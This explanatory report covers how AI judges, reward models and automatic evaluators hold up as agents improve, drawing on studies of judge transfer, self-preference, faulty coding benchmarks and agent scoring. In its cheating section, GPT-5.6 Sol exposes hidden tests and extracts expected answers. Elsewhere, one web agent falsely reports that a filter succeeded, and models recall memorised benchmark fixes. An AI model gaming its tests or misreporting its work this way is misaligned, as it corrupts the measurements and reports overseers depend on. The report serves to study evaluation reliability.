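No agent falls between the groups, so the exact cutoff doesn't matter. The weak group represents the models that exist when someone trains a judge, and the strong group represents later releases. The strong agents are mostly larger as well as newer, so the study can't separate the effect of age from the effect of size.

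Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) on judgements written by GPT-4o, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate correct judgements. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make a correct judgement more probable relative to an incorrect judgement of the same pair. The third method combines the two. For each judge and method, they trained one version on weak responses and another on strong responses.

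Each pair contained a right and a wrong response from the same agent, so a judge couldn't pick the right one by recognizing which model wrote it. No judge assessed its own model's responses.

### One judge's scores

The study's measures are all differences between consistent accuracies. Write $A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ for the accuracy on strong responses of a judge trained on weak ones, and so on. Then

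$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FutureProof} &= A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})\\
\text{RefreshAdvantage} &= A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})\\
\text{BackCompatibility} &= A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})\\
\text{CompatibilityShift} &= A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})
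\end{aligned}$$

These four use questions that the judge did not see in training. QuestionGen is a judge's accuracy on unseen questions minus its accuracy on its training questions. Both accuracies are measured on new responses from the same group of agents that the judge was trained on.

Ministral 8B, trained with SFT and DPO together on DeepScaleR, had these accuracies (in percent):

| | Weak responses, seen questions | Weak responses, unseen questions | Strong responses, seen questions | Strong responses, unseen questions |
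|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak responses | 61.39 | 56.72 | 56.41 | 53.26 |
| Trained on strong responses | 62.25 | 58.82 | 67.30 | 60.86 |

The measures follow by subtraction:

| Measure | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | 53.26 − 56.72 | −3.46 |
| RefreshAdvantage | 60.86 − 53.26 | +7.60 |
| BackCompatibility | 58.82 − 56.72 | +2.10 |
| CompatibilityShift | 58.82 − 60.86 | −2.04 |
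| QuestionGen (weak) | 56.72 − 61.39 | −4.67 |
| QuestionGen (strong) | 60.86 − 67.30 | −6.44 |

Training the judge on strong responses helped by 7.60 points on strong responses but only 2.10 points on weak ones. The gains would be equal if the additive model held, so the 5.50-point difference is an interaction between judge and agents.

### Newer agents

On DeepScaleR, all nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues report results only for the two Mistral judges, the losses were 0.1 to 1.8 points. Each test had 2,500 pairs, so the margin of error on each difference is nearly 3 points. Seven of the nine DeepScaleR losses exceed that margin, but none of the MMLU-Pro losses do.

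These losses probably occur because strong agents' responses are harder to judge, perhaps because their wrong answers are more plausible, rather than because the training data is out of date. Before any training, the same three models were 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on strong responses than on weak ones on DeepScaleR. The average gap was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges.

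RefreshAdvantage is better evidence about stale training data, because both versions of the judge face the same test. It was positive for every judge and method, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points on DeepScaleR and from 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. SFT alone gained at most 2 points from newer responses. (The study's text credits the 7.6 to Mistral 24B with DPO, but its raw accuracies give 4.4 there, and 7.6 for the Ministral judge above.)

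Transfer worked better from strong responses to weak ones. On weak DeepScaleR responses, judges trained on strong responses scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on weak ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can replace an old one with minimal loss. That is a fair summary, but the old judge, trained on weak responses, still scored higher on weak responses in six of nine cases. With Mistral 24B and the combined method, the old judge leads by 2.9 points on weak responses and the new one leads by 5.9 on strong responses. The new judge is therefore better overall only if more than about a third of the responses come from strong agents. A developer re-scoring an archive of old responses might do better to keep the old judge.

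The judges' ranking carried over quite well, even though their accuracy levels didn't. For the nine judges trained on weak responses, the rankings on weak and strong DeepScaleR responses have a correlation of about 0.96 and differ only by two swaps between neighbours and one tie. Choosing a judge by its performance on older agents would have worked well here, largely because the judges differed so much, with the best scoring over 30 points higher than the worst.

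Singh and colleagues also continued training the old DPO judges on strong responses, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch. For the two Mistral judges, full retraining still gave 4.3 and 3.7 points higher raw accuracy on strong responses to unseen questions, which doesn't support their claim that continued training nearly eliminates its advantage. Ministral's FutureProof score improved from −1.55 to −0.44, but only because the judge got worse on weak responses while its accuracy on strong ones stayed the same, so FutureProof has to be read alongside the underlying accuracies.

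### Unseen questions

On DeepScaleR, 17 of 18 trained judges did worse on unseen questions, and the average loss was 4.9 points. The largest loss was 10.2 points, for Mistral 24B trained on strong responses with the combined method. All 12 MMLU-Pro judges also did worse on unseen questions.

On DeepScaleR, the untrained models scored only 0.3 points lower on average on the unseen questions, so those questions weren't much harder, and the training itself must account for most of the drop. A judge may have partly memorized the answers to the questions it trained on, which would help it grade a new response without following the reasoning. Its accuracy on familiar questions would then overstate how well it judges.

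This was also a mild change of questions, because the unseen ones came from the same dataset.

### How each agent gets its own question set

A pair needs a right and a wrong response from the same agent. If an agent got a question right all 20 times, or wrong all 20 times, Singh and colleagues discarded that question for that agent. For an agent with probability $r$ of answering correctly, the chance that the question survives is

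$$1 - r^{20} - (1-r)^{20}.$$

The chance of keeping a question depends on $r$, the agent's chance of answering it correctly. It is almost 100% at $r = 0.5$ and about 88% at $r = 0.9$, but only 18% at $r = 0.99$ or $r = 0.01$. Weak agents therefore lose many hard questions, and strong agents lose many easy ones. On DeepScaleR, 36% of questions remained for Gemma 2 9B and 65% for Mistral Small 24B. On MMLU-Pro, 34% remained for Llama 3.3 70B and 79% for Qwen2 7B.

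A judge's accuracy on Gemma's and Llama's responses is measured on different questions, so the questions alone could explain a gap between the two. Singh and colleagues dealt with this at the level of groups by removing every question that appeared in only the weak set or only the strong set, so FutureProof compares the two sets on the same questions.

The matching narrows the reference class because it leaves only questions that at least one weak agent sometimes got right. This excludes problems that only the newer models can solve, which are the ones where a developer with a new model would most want a reliable judge.

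### Self-preference in prompted judges

Many developers prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge instead of training one. Larger models tend to agree with people more often in this role, according to *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025). But they can still be biased, and the amount varies by model and type of bias. In tests from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 95% on resisting three of seven kinds of bias without special instructions. The smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 51% on resisting appeals to authority, and 75% once the prompt described that bias.

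Self-preference, a judge's tendency to vote for its own responses, matters most when a developer uses the same model to compete and to judge. It depends on which judge is paired with which agent, so adjusting for question difficulty won't remove it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) credits Panickssery and colleagues with finding in 2024 that leading models recognize and favour their own outputs, and that better recognition is correlated with more favouritism.

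A judge's own response may also be the better one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by comparing the score a judge gives its own response with a separate "gold" judgement of quality. But even when the judge's own response is known to be worse, a vote for it may not be favouritism. A question that a model answered wrongly is probably hard for it, so it may be guessing when it judges, and a judge that guesses at random votes for its own wrong answer half the time.

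In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore added a control. They replaced the judge's wrong response with another model's wrong response to the same question, measured the vote again, and counted only the excess vote for the judge's own response as self-preference. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers about 42.7%, an excess of 19.3 points.

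In 37,448 comparisons that repeated the set-ups of four earlier studies, guessing and similar errors accounted for 89.6% of AI judges' measured preference for their own outputs. After controlling for these errors, half the experiments no longer had statistically significant results, and different judges looked most biased. On a coding test, Qwen2.5 72B moved from third-least biased to most biased.

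The excess is small on average but large in some cases. It was 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, and larger judges generally showed a larger excess, though the MMLU figures come from only 50 to 60 questions per judge. GPT-4's excess on news summaries was negative, meaning it was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models'. The judges in these experiments are old by 2026 standards, so the low average may not hold for current ones.

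Errors from guessing are less likely to push the judge's own model up a ranking, but they still give every agent undeserved credit on questions the judge can't answer.

### Judging a model that is better than the judge

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct responses and fails 90% of wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. Both scores are too low, but they rank the models correctly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula and shows that the same distortion affects win rates.

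The judge ranks the two models correctly here only because it makes errors at the same rate for both. If it passes only 80% of the better model's correct responses, perhaps because it can't evaluate the more advanced ones, that model's score falls to 76.5%, which puts it in second place.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an AI judge's ranking of models can be the complete reverse of their true ranking. This can happen, for example, if a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and its answers are used as the answer key. If model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, their true scores are 85 and 95. But on the 20 questions the judge got wrong, right answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85.

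When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to score the ten leading models of July 2024, the resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. They also show that a judge known only to agree with the truth 90% of the time could score any given model up to 10 points too high or too low. Two models would therefore have to differ by more than 20 points to guarantee that the judge ranked them correctly.

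One way to correct an AI judge's scores is to pay experts to grade a small sample. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 responses. Experts grade 200 other responses from the same model and pass 76%, while the judge passes 82% of those 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample was 6 points too high, so the corrected score for the model is 74%.

The correction removes the bias, but its precision depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, then even with unlimited judge verdicts, the expert labels are worth at most

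$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit. They then show that if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model is right, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. In that case, 200 expert labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most 400 expert labels.

A judge can easily reach high agreement with experts when the model is usually right, since passing every response is enough. If a model is right 90% of the time, a more realistic judge might pass 90% of the responses and agree with the experts on 90%, wrongly passing as many as it wrongly fails. The squared correlation between this judge's verdicts and the experts' ($\rho^2$) is about 0.20, so adding the judge's verdicts makes 200 expert labels worth about 249.

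The result relies on several assumptions:

- Each response is simply right or wrong, and so is each verdict. Letting the judge give probabilities helps somewhat, but a similar limit of two applies to the standard correction method.
- The experts grade a random sample. Choosing which responses to grade more cleverly might help, though it rarely did so by more than a factor of two in the experiments.
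- Nothing is known in advance about the judge's bias on the new model.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

The last assumption fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge scores a weak model. In the main experiments on MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

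The assumption about bias matters most for transfer. If a judge were equally biased for every model, its rankings would be correct without any expert labels, and a correction measured on last year's model would work on this year's. Dorner and colleagues don't assume this, and the reversal example shows why. The theorem limits how much a judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed to estimate a new model's score without trusting an earlier correction. It doesn't prove that judges rank new models badly.

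### Reward models and RewardBench 2

The best evidence that rankings can carry over comes from reward models, which give each response a numerical score instead of comparing two responses. Developers use them to guide training and to pick the best of several responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased messages from real users. On most of the test, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones.

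Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, so their level of accuracy didn't carry over. Part of the drop comes from the format, because the original test had only one wrong response per prompt and the new one usually has three. A model that rates the correct response above any single wrong one 90% of the time would rate it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

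Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness. They used one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and had each of 113 reward models select the response it scored highest. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship for coding and maths.

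This is strong evidence of transfer to new questions, but weaker evidence of transfer to new agents, because one fairly small model wrote all the responses. The correlation is also higher because the study covered a wide range of reward models, so it is less useful for choosing between two good ones. That choice also depends on the type of question. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's best 8B reward model averaged 84.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, averaged 79.5, but Gemini scored higher on maths, by 89.8 to 77.6.

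Rankings predicted results much less well when the reward models guided training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of them to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good results if they came from the same family line as the model being trained and had learned from similar prompts. Reward models built from a different starting model did much worse, and some of the highest scorers on the benchmark often failed to improve the trained model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

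## Automatic scoring of AI agents as the agents improve

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to repair software or shop online. People can usually tell whether it did what the user asked, but checking every run by hand is slow, so developers rely on automatic evaluators. These may be software tests, rules that compare the agent's answer with a stored one, or AI judges that read the record of the run. A developer who has checked an evaluator against human judgments on one generation of agents may keep using it on the next, which succeeds more often and may fail in different ways.

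### One evaluator, weak and strong agents

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of successful runs and rejects 90% of failed ones. Statisticians call the share of successes it accepts its sensitivity, and the share of failures it rejects its specificity. An agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time gets a score of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The same sum for two better agents gives:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | "Success" verdicts that are right | "Failure" verdicts that are right |
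|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 50% |

The evaluator agrees with the truth on 90% of runs in every row, yet it overstates the weakest agent's success rate, understates the strongest agent's, and measures an 80-point improvement as 64 points. If a developer trains the weakest agent on the runs that the evaluator accepted, half of the training examples are failures. With the strongest agent, nearly all the accepted runs are successes, but so are half of the runs recorded as failures, which is a problem for anyone who reads those runs to find out what to fix.

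If $p$ is the reported success rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the true rate is

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For the strongest agent, this gives (0.82 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.9, the correct value. The formula comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI judges. The formula works only if the evaluator does better than chance. To estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, the developer needs people to label a sample of successes and a sample of failures.

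Those estimates add uncertainty. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the corrected 90% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, even if the developer scores the agent on a million runs. Nearly all of that comes from the labelled successes, because a strong agent's score depends mostly on how often the evaluator accepts good work. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then using the rest of the budget to label whichever kind of run affects the margin more.

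Developers would save a lot of labelling if they could reuse error rates measured on an older agent. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid, however much the success rate has changed, if the verdict depends only on whether the run succeeded. That assumption is hard to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two peer reviewers had made similar points. It applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviewers, though the labelled sample had no such pairs, and called the assumption "plausible but untested". For judges of single responses, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a biology example in which using shared error rates across models turned one model's true 5-point lead into an estimated 33-point deficit.

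### Web agents

Web agents are useful for studying whether scoring error rates change with the agent, because researchers have paid people to label many of their runs. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They doubted the success rates near 90% that developers had reported for two agents, Operator and Browser Use, on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. A simple program that ran a Google search and opened one of the results could solve 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. WebVoyager's AI judge also tended to accept false claims in the agents' final answers.

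On the new tasks, at least two people labelled each run from the screenshots and the list of actions, and a third settled any disagreement. They put Operator's success rate at 61% and Browser Use's at 30%. Xue and colleagues then built a judge, WebJudge, which lists the requirements of a task and picks out the relevant screenshots before it gives a verdict. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, it compared with people as follows:

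| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, judge | Agreement | Failures the judge passed | Successes the judge failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 86.0% | 14% | 13% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 14% | 12% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 81.4% | 21% | 14% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 86.7% | 16% | 7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 79.1% | 28% | 16% |
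| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 81.8% | 37% | 6% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The judge and the people disagreed on 18.2% of Operator's runs, and the judge gave Operator a success rate 10.5 points higher than the people did. The judge must therefore have wrongly passed (18.2 + 10.5)/2 = 14.35% of all runs. Operator failed 38.7% of its runs, so the judge passed 37% of the failures.

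GPT-4o passed about 16% of the four weaker agents' failures overall. Operator's figure is based on about 116 failed runs and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With the stricter o4-mini as the judge, all the figures are lower, but Operator's is still the highest. That judge passed between 5% and 10% of the weaker agents' failures, 10% of Claude 3.7's and 17% of Operator's.

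The judge passed Operator's failures nearly twice as often as Browser Use's, but the agreement rate doesn't show this because it is almost the same for both agents.

A likely reason is that Operator's failures were closer to successes. About 58% of its errors involved filters or sorting, such as setting the wrong range of values, whereas the weaker agents often repeated themselves or gave up early. A wrong filter in a hundred screenshots is easier to miss than a failure to reach the right page. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and the tasks Operator failed were also harder on average.

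The correction formula makes the score less accurate here. If a developer had corrected Operator's score using the GPT-4o judge's error rates on the four weaker agents, it would have risen from 72% to 77%. The true score was 61%.

The ranking carried over much better. The judge ranked the six agents in the same order as the people did, except that it swapped SeeAct and Browser Use, which were less than a point apart. But it widened Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 from 5 points to 12.

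Xue and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people about 85% of the time, and they claim "excellent generalization capabilities" based on five other benchmarks. The data for that claim come from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models and had six experts label them. A second expert relabelled GPT-4o's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the original label 89.3% of the time, so even expert labels are disputable in about one case in ten.

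Lù and colleagues tested 12 AI judges and found that none was best on every benchmark. Their overall most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had these results on four of the five (the agents succeeded only eight times on the fifth):

| Benchmark | Agents' success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | "Success" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (basic workplace software tasks) | 58% | 95% | 7% | 95% |
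| WebArena (shops, forums, maps) | 38% | 89% | 24% | 70% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 29% | 86% | 20% | 63% |
| WorkArena++ (longer workplace tasks) | 15% | 56% | 6% | 63% |

The two workplace benchmarks use the same software, and the judge accepted failures at about the same rate on both, but its "success" verdicts were right 95% of the time on one and 63% on the other, which has longer tasks. Most of the drop is the base-rate effect calculated above, since the agents seldom succeeded on the longer tasks. If the judge had still accepted 95% of successes there, 74% of its "success" verdicts would have been right. The rest of the drop comes from the judge missing nearly half of the real successes.

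Fixed rules made different errors. Across all the benchmarks, they accepted only 56% of the runs that the experts counted as successful. One WebArena rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a run in which the agent gave that answer in a full sentence.

These errors affected some agents more than others. GPT-4o's success rate was 31.3% according to the experts but 16.3% under the rules, while Qwen2.5-VL's was 22.3% and 19.5%. The rules understated GPT-4o's rate by 15 points and Qwen's by only 3, which put the worse agent ahead. Qwen's 3-point lead under the rules could easily be due to chance, but a user who relied on them would have missed GPT-4o's real 9-point lead. The GPT-4o judge ranked all four agents in the same order as the experts, but it overstated Qwen's success rate by 9 points and Llama 3.3's by less than 1. The judge's errors varied by agent but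 did not simply grow with the agent's ability.

Some of the judge's mistakes came from relying on what the agent wrote. In one run, an agent tried and failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase.

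### Faulty software tests

Software tests look more objective than an AI judge because they run the agent's code and check what it does. AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of coding ability for about 18 months. It has 500 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and must change the code. It passes if the changed code passes hidden tests, which come from the change the project's programmers made.

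Three experts had reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

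The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests would be more common. The 82 are 16.4% of all 500 tasks, though the real share could be higher because nobody re-examined the other 362.

A fault rate of 16.4% matters little for a weak agent and a great deal for a strong one. Suppose the tests on those tasks reject every correct solution, the other tests are perfect, and the agent is equally good at both groups of tasks:

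| Tasks the agent really solves | Benchmark score | Recorded failures that are the tests' fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 97% | 81% | 84% |

A faulty test lowers an agent's score only if the agent would otherwise have passed the task. Weak agents fail most tasks with faulty tests anyway, so the faults are hard to notice and do little harm. The top score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. On these assumptions, an agent with that score could gain almost no points by writing better code.

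An agent could still raise its score from memory, because the tasks and their solutions are public. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them, occasionally word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter appeared in a later version of the software. Two agents that each solve 95% of the sound tasks would both score 79% if they failed all the faulty tests. If one of them passed half of the faulty tests from memory, it would score 88%, and recall would decide the ranking of the top agents.

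OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed those and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

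The leading agent scored 80.3%, although no agent that relied on skill alone could score much above 70% if every broken task rejected correct solutions. This is partly because some broken tasks have the opposite fault, with tests so thin that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers gave this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Agents may also have guessed or remembered what the strict tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the fixes from the projects' version histories. These errors push scores in both directions, so dividing the 80.3% by the share of sound tasks would not correct it.

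### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026, the non-profit research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks, and the model's result changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treated cheating. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests on one task, and extracted the source code containing the expected answer on another.

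METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends on what one does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

None of the three ways to treat a run that cheated is clearly right, because the run shows that the agent could get past the scorer but not whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have, and counting it as a success assumes that the agent could have, or that the difference doesn't matter. Leaving the run out assumes that the agent would have done about as well on such tasks as on others of similar length.

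With earlier agents, it hardly mattered how cheating was counted. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 48 are honest failures and 2 are cheats. Its success rate is 50% if cheats count as failures, 51% if they are excluded and 52% if they count as successes. If a later agent has 50 honest successes, 20 honest failures and 30 cheats, those rates become 50%, 71% and 80%. The scorer hasn't changed, but it is reliable only when agents that pass have usually done the work, and that is no longer true often enough.

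The length of the tasks makes the problem worse. METR estimates the horizon from success rates on tasks of different lengths, so a strong agent's estimate depends heavily on the few very long tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of them, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range the suite can measure reliably.

METR gave an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even its rank depends on the scoring rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far above both.

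METR said that it didn't consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions. All three estimates account only for the cheating that METR detected, so a cheat it missed would count as a success in each of them.

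### Checking the evaluator again

These cases suggest checking an evaluator against human judgment whenever the agent changes. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of an AI data analyst on 153 numerical tasks, explains why human labels are hard to avoid. A score depends on both how often the agent is right and how often the grader notices, and the two can't be separated from the score alone. The paper advises developers to label a representative sample and publish the result beside the score. To reduce the labeling work, it tested a quick review in which people read only extracts from the output. Their verdicts matched the final human label 89% of the time.

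Most human checks of automatic scoring in 2026 papers are small. In *DR-Arena* (2026), which scores AI research assistants, two experts reviewed 30 contests between agents. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three annotators scored 50 steps from 25 tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) had a person label 120 of its 3,759 runs by ten web agents, or about 12 runs per agent. Samples this small can show that an evaluator is accurate on average, but 12 runs can't show whether it has become too lenient with one agent.

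High average agreement can also hide a specific kind of error. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic evaluators to 2,160 runs on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An AI judge that scored the same run twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But human labelers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early, and the AI judges passed between 9 and 11 of them. A simple check that used no AI model caught all 11. These cases make up 0.5% of the runs, so a judge could miss every one and still have a high agreement rate.

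Labelling enough runs to correct each agent's score takes a lot of human work. Online-Mind2Web needed at least 600 human verdicts per agent, two for each of 300 runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends separate labels for each model, which doubles the number of labels needed to compare two models. Checking software tests takes even more work per item, because an engineer has to understand the code. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews, and the engineers' part of the SWE-Bench Pro audit took about 1,430.

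Finding out that an evaluator has stopped working takes fewer labels than correcting it. If WebJudge's error rates on the four weaker agents had also held for Operator, about 90% of its "success" verdicts on Operator would have been right, but only 80% were. Suppose a developer labels 100 randomly chosen "success" verdicts and investigates if 16 or more are wrong. This rule catches the problem about 87% of the time if a fifth of all the judge's "success" verdicts are wrong, and raises a false alarm roughly 5% of the time if only a tenth are. The 100 labels wouldn't have been enough to correct Operator's score, because they leave out successful runs that the judge marked as failures, but they would probably have shown that the old correction was unsafe to use.

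Developers can also have people label the runs where labels are most informative. *Back to Basics* uses two automatic graders, an AI judge and a set of programmed checks, which agree on 93.1% of runs. Its human audit oversampled the runs where the graders disagree, then weighted each group by its real share of runs. People still have to label some runs where the graders agree, since only a person can find a mistake that both graders made.

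The human labels can drift as well. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an agent in commercial use and found that changes in who reviewed its work had hidden a real improvement until the results were adjusted for the mix of reviewers. The agent's performance also sometimes changed when the company had recorded no new release, so a developer who checks the evaluator only after a release could miss some of the changes.

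## Predicting how new AI models will score

Running a new model on dozens of benchmarks takes a lot of computing time, and human checks of the scoring add to the cost. Developers and users would often rather predict a result from results they already have. That can mean three different things:

- Predicting a known model on new items. The model has answered many questions, and somebody wants to know whether it will get a different one right.
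- Predicting a new model on known items. Other models have answered a whole benchmark, and somebody wants the new model's score without running all of it.
- Predicting a new model on new items. Nobody has results for either.

In the additive model, a new item has unknown difficulty and a new AI model has unknown skill. The interactions are unknown in all three cases.

### How an assessor works

To train an assessor, a developer runs an AI system on a few thousand questions and marks each answer right or wrong. The assessor learns to predict the mark from a description of the question. Given a description of a new question, it then estimates the probability that the system will answer correctly, before anyone runs the system on it. A company could use that probability to send hard questions to a more expensive model or to a person.

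Researchers usually report two figures for an assessor. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a random question the system got right than to a random question it got wrong. Suppose an assessor gives 90%, 80% and 40% to three questions that the system gets right, and 60% and 20% to two that it gets wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes six pairs, and five are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

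Halving every probability would leave the AUROC unchanged, so researchers also need to measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low. To calculate the expected calibration error, they group questions by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. If the assessor rates 100 questions at about 80% and the system solves 70 of them, the gap for that group is about 0.10. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group. A low calibration error isn't enough by itself, because an assessor that gives every question the system's overall success rate is well calibrated on similar questions but has an AUROC of 0.5.

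### Rating questions by their demands

Most assessors work from the text of the question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question on 18 scales, according to how much it demands of whoever answers it. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Levels run from 0 to "5 or more". For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. A language model assigned the ratings from written rubrics, and Zhou and colleagues checked how well its ratings agreed with people's.

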